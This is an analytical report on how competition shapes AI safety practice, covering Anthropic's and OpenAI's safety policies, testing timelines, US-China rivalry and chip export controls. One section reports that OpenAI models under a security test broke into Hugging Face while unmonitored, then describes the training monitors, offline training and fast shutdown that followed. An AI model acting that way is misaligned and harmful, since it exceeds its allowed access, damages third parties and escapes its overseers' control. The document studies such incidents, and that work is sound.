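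Anthropic gave its rivals' conduct as the main reason for the change. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, safety tests that gave ambiguous results, and future security requirements that no company could meet alone.

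Anthropic's policy change is the clearest documented case of competition weakening a safety rule, because the company itself cites competition as the reason. That may not be the whole explanation, since a company that wants to keep releasing models benefits from arguing that its rivals are reckless. The change concerned a possible future pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and the new policy is not evidence that it tested any model for less time.

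The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because it had always contained an escape clause, as Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI that quotes the successive versions. The original clause of 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly malicious developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In 2026 Anthropic replaced its strict requirements, which it could relax if rivals were careless, with looser ones that it tightens if rivals are careful or far behind.

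Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, particularly because the new policy makes the company more transparent by requiring regular public risk reports and a published list of safety goals. The loss of the promise worried them less than it worried others, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They think it is better to be honest about such limits than to retain a promise the company would not follow. A strict promise also gives a company a reason not to notice that its model has crossed a threshold. But a promise to pause made it embarrassing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and admitting high risk in a published report will not cause the same alarm. Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will copy the retreat without copying the new reports. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum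 of staff or spending for its safety goals, whatever anyone else did. That would have been fairly cheap, and the argument about rivals does not explain why Anthropic left it out.

### When Anthropic would still delay

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has an appendix covering three situations involving competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research doubles the speed of AI progress. Anthropic said in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

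In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It then promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This turns the theory that a lead allows time for safety into a company rule. But clear evidence is hard to get, because rivals may have stronger models than they have released. Anthropic could therefore be well ahead without being sure of it, and the promise would not apply.

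The second promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or one on the way, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It commits Anthropic to match or exceed those competitors' overall precautions, and to delay until it does. A single careless competitor, Chinese or American, would release Anthropic from this promise. The logic resembles the pacing equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each firm holds back because it expects the other to.

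The third concerns particular safeguards. If a competitor adopts a safeguard significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could match it with similar or less effort, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do so. It does not promise to hold back a model in the meantime.

None of the three requires a delay in the most awkward situation, where several companies are closely matched and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too, but leaves the decision to itself. If it justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those of other companies, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. When Anthropic thinks the risk across the industry is high, it must also explain how it compares with competitors and what it has done to press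 for regulation.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI updated the rules it uses to judge dangerous abilities. In the accompanying summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this statement from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and others.

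The full clause, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is broader in one respect, since it also covers a rival that has developed such a system without releasing it. It sets stricter conditions than the quoted sentence suggests. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of risk only if:

- this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
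- OpenAI publicly admits that it is making the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to prove this.

The clause concerns safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and does not allow OpenAI to skip tests. Because any change has to be public, outsiders should be able to tell if OpenAI ever uses the clause.

The conditions are easier to meet when the rival is very careless. If another company has already released a dangerous capability without safeguards, OpenAI could argue that lowering its own safeguards adds little to the total risk, and it could easily remain more protective than that company. Any other developer could make the same argument, and they might all end up with safeguards only slightly better than those of the least careful company.

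Under another, less conspicuous passage, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, considers the risk from comparable models at other companies whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Rivals' conduct can therefore influence an ordinary release decision without a formal adjustment or the public admission that goes with one.

The 2025 wording still appears to be in force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, keeps the older rules in use alongside its own. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. It was still applying the framework in September, when it published *Path to Astra*, an assessment of its next major model. No replacement seems to be public yet.

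### Automated tests and slower ones

OpenAI's defence of shorter testing depends on what automated tests can do. The framework distinguishes "scalable evaluations", which software can run and mark, from "deep dives", which include attacks on the model by human experts and laboratory biology experiments. Software can put thousands of questions to a model in parallel and repeat them for the next version, so much of an old testing programme may now take far less time without losing quality. OpenAI said it needed such tests because it was improving its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

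But the automated tests are the only ones OpenAI requires for every covered model. If a model stays below the warning level on those, the Safety Advisory Group may decide that nothing more is necessary. The group uses deep dives when it wants more evidence, and OpenAI commits to independent testing only when it thinks a model warrants it and testing is "available and feasible". OpenAI can therefore release a model quickly, without any of the slower tests, and still comply with the rules.

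Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low. Passing them does not show that the risk is high either, because answering questions is not the same as growing a pathogen. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The pace of development therefore undermined the trial even though nobody cancelled it. Competition probably contributes to that pace, though a company with no rivals would have the same problem if its models improved quickly enough.

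### OpenAI slows down after a break-in

The best evidence that cutting corners doesn't fully explain safety failures is an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

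Soon afterwards OpenAI found that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a separate model still in development. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them with little or no human help. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model's hacking abilities before release (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

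Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also suspended about two weeks of training on models it was preparing for release. It also reports that OpenAI kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software rewards good results. Amelia Glaese, a vice president for research and safety, said that staff could not resume their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level and was describing the safeguards for its release.

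The new monitoring software checks every fragment of text that a model produces during training and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This adds about 20% to the compute required, Constantin reports, so a training run that would otherwise take 50 days might take about 60 on the same chips. OpenAI made the checks mandatory for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. It added more safeguards in November, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It now trains models without an internet connection, halts the work automatically if a model gets online anyway, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

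OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September, and its leaders acknowledged that this had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. In the same statement, they asked for common standards so that careful developers would not lose ground. OpenAI also had strong reasons to act because one of its models had attacked another company. The episode shows that a company can slow down after a serious incident despite competition. It is weaker evidence about what companies do before anything has gone wrong, and the missing monitoring before the break-in suggests that OpenAI was less careful then.

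Journalists and OpenAI also disagree about what happened to the people who did this work. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says the team still exists. Neither account establishes how many staff did the assessments before and after July, which would be more informative than the team's name.

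### Assessors inside the companies

Outside testers have usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that this is now too late, because a capable model with bad goals could already do harm during training or internal tests. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, which supports his argument.

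The companies have begun to give outside evaluators earlier access. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that he intended to place independent evaluators in the company's development teams. In October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

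This is an improvement on a few days with a shared connection. An assessor who follows a model for months can notice that a company has dropped a test, which someone who sees only the finished product cannot. They could also make a company's restraint believable to its rivals, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested. But the arrangements are voluntary, like the audits in the White House Accord, so no law obliges either company to continue them. Chan's worry about staying on good terms with the companies also applies to assessors who work inside them.

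Anthropic's written policy requires much less outside review than the company now provides. It requires an outside review of a risk report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information a researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment, but Anthropic can release a model without waiting for them.

### The figure of 40 to 60 percent

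Some websites say that competition has cut evaluation time at the major AI companies by 40% to 60%, and credit the figure to RAND. *Racing Dynamics*, a machine-written wiki page, puts the claim in quotation marks but provides no title, link or page number. Elsewhere, the page mentions a RAND paper about the race to AGI, but doesn't attribute the figure to it.

The wiki's supporting table is also unreliable. It lists testing times before and after the launch of ChatGPT, with reductions of at least 68% in every row, and cites the wiki itself as the source. Some of the arithmetic is wrong, since a cut from 12–16 weeks to 4–6 weeks is a reduction of about 63% to 67%, not the 68% to 70% listed. The page also presents RAND's figure of 40% to 60% as independent confirmation, although that range doesn't overlap with the reductions in the table.

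RAND may have published the number, but nobody who repeats it seems to cite a RAND source, so it is not evidence until somebody does.

### Why days are a poor measure

Even a reliable count of days would only partly show how thorough the testing was. A tester who can put 1,000 questions a day to a model asks 21,000 in three weeks, while one who can put 10,000 a day asks 30,000 in three days, a seventh of the time. But more computing power will not make cells in a laboratory grow much faster, so three days is too short for a test that depends on growing them.

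The time needed for final testing also depends on how much a company already knows about the model. A company that tests several checkpoints during training may need only a few days to check the final version, while another may start from nothing. A small update to a familiar model also needs less work than a new generation. The six months for GPT-4 and the few days for o3 may not cover the same tasks, so comparing them is less informative than it looks.

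Testing more often can make the tests worse. Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment after every three months of improvements to a model, and in October 2024 it extended this to six. It said it had found that the shorter interval made staff run frequent evaluations when they could have been running more thorough ones and improving their methods. This explanation is plausible, even though it is convenient for a company that wants fewer obligations. Anyone who only counted tests would have recorded the change as a decline in safety testing.

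Companies could publish better information with each major model:

- when each group of testers first received the model, and how that version differed from the one released;
- how many staff hours and how much compute went into testing, counted separately from repairs;
- what access outside testers had, including usage limits and whether they could train the model further or switch off its refusals;
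- which planned tests were unfinished on the day of release;
- whether any result delayed or changed the release;
- which serious faults came to light only afterwards.

The list of unfinished tests would probably be the most useful, because it would show which tests a company thought necessary but didn't finish before release. To isolate the effect of competition, researchers could compare a company's releases just before or after a rival's launch with its releases in quieter months. If companies left more tests unfinished when a rival was about to launch, that would be much stronger evidence than anyone has now.

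## How much of the pressure comes from China?

American AI companies feel pressure from each other, from Chinese developers, and from the US government, which cites China as a reason to move quickly. Most of the day-to-day pressure appears to come from other American companies. China has more influence on regulation, because politicians and lobbyists invoke the fear of losing to China when they oppose laws that would slow every American company at once.

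### The nearest rival is American

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the top American developers seldom lead one another by more than a few months, or China by more than six to 12 months. He also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend). A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only about an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over China.

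In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, enmity is how much a developer minds losing. If enmity can differ between rivals, the model suggests that a Chinese developer nine months behind puts more pressure on the leader to cut safety than an American one three months behind only if the Chinese developer's enmity is more than three times as high. Such a large difference in enmity is possible, since a country may fear domination where a company fears lost sales, but nobody has measured it.

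People in the industry also attribute pressure to domestic rivals. The insiders who complained about OpenAI's shorter tests blamed competition from Google, Meta and xAI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed and described a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning this race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic hopes to show by example that a careful company can succeed, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that its success also gives the others a reason to speed up.

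Chinese developers put commercial pressure on American ones through price. R. David Edelman, the Obama administration's chief cyber diplomat, said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that some American companies privately admit to running Chinese open-weight models. They are uneasy doing so, but the models cost about 5% as much as American ones. For now, American developers are mostly losing work that doesn't need a frontier model.

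Experts rank competition among the most serious AI risks, but the largest recent survey of their views does not separate out China's share. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. "Competitive dynamics" tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity of 24 risks, at 3.49 out of 5. If companies and governments carried on as before, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance (confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competition would cause catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

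With "pragmatic and cost-effective" countermeasures, the estimate fell to about 7%. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell proportionally less, both from about 21% to 12%. This may mean experts consider competition unusually manageable, but Saeri and colleagues left the countermeasures vague, so one expert may have imagined a treaty with China and another a domestic law.

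The study's definition of competitive dynamics covers both developers and "state-like actors", so a high rating could reflect competition between OpenAI and Google, between the United States and China, or both. Only experts in the area rated this risk. When the whole panel chose the three risks that worried them most, competition was not among the five most common choices.

### Is China in the same race?

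Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American companies have oversold the AI race with China because it serves their interests. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's main economic planning body compares AI to steam engines, electricity and the internet. According to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the Communist Party wants to know what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals in the next five years.

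The government has also made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. Chinese AI companies also spend much less than American ones. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Kyle Chan, who made a similar case in testimony to Congress, told Brookings that Chinese policymakers are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled".

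A published plan that leaves out AGI is weak evidence of what officials discuss in private. The lack of centralised compute is stronger evidence, because a government could hardly take over the chips of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance without anyone noticing. Low spending is ambiguous. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on ever larger models would make no sense for Chinese companies, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. If these shortages explain the low spending, Chinese companies could spend more once they can get more chips.

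There is also evidence that the race is real. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", though the wording is cautious and the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI". 80,000 Hours reports that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. A former Biden White House adviser testified to the Senate that China invests heavily in energy, talent and compute and meaningfully lags only in compute (Chhabra 2025).

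China can be a dangerous competitor even if it doesn't want AGI. A Chinese developer six months behind American ones will have today's American hacking abilities in six months, whatever its government believes about superintelligence. Even Edelman, who calls the race partly a "rationalization of policy" on the American side, thinks it is more deeply rooted in Chinese politics than in American politics.

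President Trump describes the race in much stronger terms, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Bauschard (2026) replies in *The Race to What?* that different countries could lead in frontier models, robots, cyber defence and factory automation. One country might release the best model in September and lose first place in October. A permanent winner is plausible only if some AI system can turn a short lead into a lasting one, for example by improving itself faster than anyone can copy it. The available evidence therefore suggests a close commercial and technological contest, but not a Chinese state project to reach AGI first.

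### China as an argument against rules

Long before ChatGPT, American technology executives cited competition with China to argue for government funding and against restrictions. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

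In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill, SB 1047, also argued that regulation would help China. The bill would have been the first American law to require companies to test powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because, he said, it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, so the campaign may not have been decisive. California later passed a different AI safety law.

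DeepSeek then became the argument's most famous example. In January 2025 the company released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones, and said it had cost only about $6 million to train. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks thought had hamstrung American companies. But Trump revoked the order on the same day that DeepSeek released R1, so R1 is very unlikely to have been the reason.

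Amodei instead argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 made restrictions on chip sales even more important. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he said that DeepSeek was a significant new competitor but that people were overreacting, because costs were already falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's success made China more prominent in American policy but didn't settle what that policy should be, since Sacks and Amodei both used it to support what they already wanted.

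*Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan that the White House published in 2025, emphasised deregulation. It proposed removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, speeding up data centre construction and getting government departments, especially the Department of Defense, to buy more AI. In its submission to the plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Later in 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

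It is harder to show that the argument changed the result. Companies that fight regulation would have other arguments if China did not exist, and the Trump administration was already inclined to deregulate. But Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, called it an open secret in Washington that you can get anything done if you attach the word China to it. At the least, the argument lets a company present a commercial interest as a matter of national security, which makes refusing more awkward for a politician.

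### The September 2026 call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for slower improvement in AI models so that safety work could keep up. He worried that AI was starting to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the agents that broke into Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with him within hours. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, according to *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (NDTV, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest American developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

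In the essay, Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wrote that China limited the second step, because Chinese projects would overtake democracies that slowed down by more than their lead. He therefore wanted to keep the lead "as large as possible", as quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. To do this, he backed restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on a stronger one's answers), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

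Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". Bauschard objects that Amodei did not show how a better model would lead to military dominance, and that he assumed AI would stay obedient once China had it. The first objection is fair, at least for the passage Bauschard quotes, which offers little beyond the example of AI-driven drones. The second is less fair, because Amodei says in the same passage that Chinese projects might lose control of their systems.

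Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but he puts the American lead over China at six to 12 months. Unless the lead grows or China slows down too, the United States cannot take all that time without falling behind. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years and would therefore probably require an agreement with China.

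US officials responded to the call within two days. Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead over China, accused unnamed "negative forces" of exaggerating the danger, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, warned that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reported that Johnson still wanted some guardrails and that Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no details. Trump also argued that winning would itself help deal with the risks.

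Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, answered that the companies should slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". His answer had nothing to do with China. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported that he also suspected the companies of fearing lawsuits and of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals. That suspicion is reasonable, since a common limit on the pace of development would help whichever company was ahead when it began.

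But Sacks did not address the problem the companies had raised. Each of them can slow down alone, as Anthropic later did for six weeks, but it loses ground if the others keep going. They could also agree to slow down together, but Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. In Gan's model of three companies, a common rule reduced the danger far more than one company's restraint did. Trump and Johnson cited China to argue against that kind of rule. In this case, competition with China mattered more as a reason for the government not to help the companies stop racing each other than as a direct threat to them.

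Amodei accepts much of the reasoning that Trump and Johnson used. In his follow-up essay of 30 November, he repeated that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). All three men want the United States to stay ahead, but they disagree about whether it should give up any of its lead for safety.

### Does deregulation make both countries less secure?

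The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that when the United States and China remove safety rules to get ahead of each other, both end up less secure. His argument is most convincing for dangers that cross borders. An engineered virus would spread beyond the country whose model helped make it, and a swarm of AI agents that took over much of the internet would harm both Chinese and American users.

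It is less convincing as a description of what both countries are doing. The US federal government has removed rules and discouraged states from passing their own, while China is developing a system of AI regulation. On this evidence, the deregulation is mostly American, although a dangerous American model could still harm both countries.

Abiri's argument also depends on how much speed a country gains by dropping a rule. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in late 2025 that the United States had about ten times China's compute, and that this amounted to a lead of one to two years. The essay concluded that the effect of safety rules is so small by comparison that "even the sign is uncertain". If so, a government that drops such rules loses some protection and gains almost no speed.

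Strict rules could use up more of the US lead. Amodei now wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to help build the next one. If the lead is six to 12 months, one wait would equal between a sixth and a half of it, and each new generation of models would bring another wait. The clearest theoretical objection to Abiri is Gan's two-country scenario, in which a domestic limit on risk raised the danger worldwide because a less careful follower caught up.

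Still, a 90-day delay in the United States would not necessarily cut its lead by 90 days, because Chinese developers, like the follower in Gan's scenario, would have less to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. It concludes that release delays would probably leave the true gap unchanged, while limits on compute or automated research would use up part of the lead, but probably not all. Abiri is therefore probably right about light rules such as testing requirements. Whether Abiri is also right about a strict speed limit depends on how much of China's progress comes from following American work.

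### Can a false belief start a real race?

If countries behave like the firms in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a mistake about the other side could be enough to start a race. If American leaders sped up because they wrongly believed that China was rushing towards AGI, China's best response might be to speed up too, which would make the belief true and hide the original mistake. Outside that range, the mistake matters much less.

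Chips are the most plausible real example. Chan says American export controls have pushed China to try to reproduce almost the entire chip supply chain at home. Edelman asks whether American restrictions and rhetoric created a "self-fulfilling prophecy" by strengthening the nationalists in Beijing's internal debates. He concedes that nobody may ever know, because Xi Jinping wanted domestic chips anyway.

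Attitudes among Chinese AI developers may also be hardening. In September 2026 a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote that he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race", because other companies would build the same models if he stopped. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that he compared the prospect of Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. In the race model, that is enmity close to 1, and it mirrors Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead. Liu is only one researcher, but readers mostly supported him, and state-owned media covered his article sympathetically.

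Chinese commentators also saw the September call to slow down as hostile. In *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call on AI* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, they called it part of a "silent AI Cold War" to contain China, and thought Trump's rejection of it served the same purpose. If Chinese officials believe this, they could see even American caution as a move in the race. American language can also undercut people in China who want caution. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the AI Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for them to argue for safety guardrails.

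Four years after the first broad American chip controls, Beijing has neither pooled its companies' compute nor made AGI the centre of its national plan. If American fears could easily push China into a race to AGI, there should be more sign of it by now. Those fears may have intensified the contest over chips without changing what China mainly wants AI for.

Evidence does not seem to do much to weaken the belief in Washington that China is catching up or winning. Qian notes that people there keep saying so even though tests have consistently shown Chinese models behind. Some of them point to researchers returning to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, nobody had a clear answer, so a longer lead may not make the United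 States any more willing to use it for safety.

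## Do limits on chip sales buy time for safety or speed up the race?

Supporters of American limits on chip sales believe the limits keep China behind and give American developers time to make their models safe. Critics believe the limits push China to build its own chips and make it suspicious of any talk about safety. The limits have kept Chinese developers short of compute, and since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. There is much less evidence that anyone in the United States uses those months for safety.

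### How the controls work

The American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. The multiplication keeps a chip from rating higher just because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 2,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, so its TPP is 8,000 either way. Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 35,000 to 50,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, depending on the task, so its TPP is about 18 to 25 times as high as the Ascend's.

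Since October 2023, the main threshold for requiring a US export licence has been a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, though some weaker chips also count if they pack a lot of performance into a small area. Exporters must apply to the Commerce Department for a licence to send these chips to China, and the outcome depends largely on the department's review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless they find a strong reason to agree, while under case-by-case review they judge each sale separately. Washington can therefore allow or block these sales without changing the threshold.

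A ban on finished chips would achieve little if China could make equally good ones, so the United States also restricts the sale of chipmaking machines. Many of these come from the Netherlands and Japan, so Washington has pressed both governments to impose similar restrictions. It also claims authority over some foreign products. China already can't get EUV machines, and the remaining dispute is over the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and the foreign engineers who service them. A factory that lost those engineers could keep its machines, but a growing share of its chips would probably be faulty.

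### Four years of changing rules

The Biden administration introduced the controls in October 2022. Nvidia responded with chips that fell just below the limits, so a year later the government tightened the limits and began to restrict sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of only about 2,400 but excellent memory. Memory matters a great deal for running a finished model, and the H20 beat almost anything Chinese factories could make in volume in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*.

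The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. It also abandoned a Biden rule that would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, days before the rule was due to take effect. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's total processing performance, in return for a 25% cut for the government. He argued that the sales would help American companies stay ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). In January 2026 the Commerce Department moved licence applications for the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 was then about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, which stayed off limits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows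 Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

In November 2026, a House committee published data on licenses for AI chip sales to China. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that sellers had asked to ship, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. About 31% of them were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as alleged military-backed companies. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), the approved chips would match at least 1.7 million of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs.

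Very few of these chips seem to have reached China. About ten companies had clearance by May, but none had received any H200s. In July a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them. The low numbers are partly due to Chinese officials, who told some companies they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. The figure of nearly 900,000 is therefore a much better measure of how far American policy had moved than of China's chip supply.

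### The argument that controls buy safety

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for controls through two scenarios. In one, the United States stops smuggling, closes the gaps in its rules on chipmaking machines and rented chips, and blocks distillation. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, the United States loosens its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them faster than its rivals adopt theirs and sells cheap AI around the world, and its hackers get much better tools.

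The argument for safety has three steps.

- With less compute, Chinese developers train smaller models and run fewer experiments. Better algorithms cannot fully make up for this, because finding them also takes compute.
- The American lead grows, and it grows faster as models begin to help build their successors.
- American companies no longer fear that a rival will overtake them, so they can afford to test their models properly, and the government can afford to make rules.

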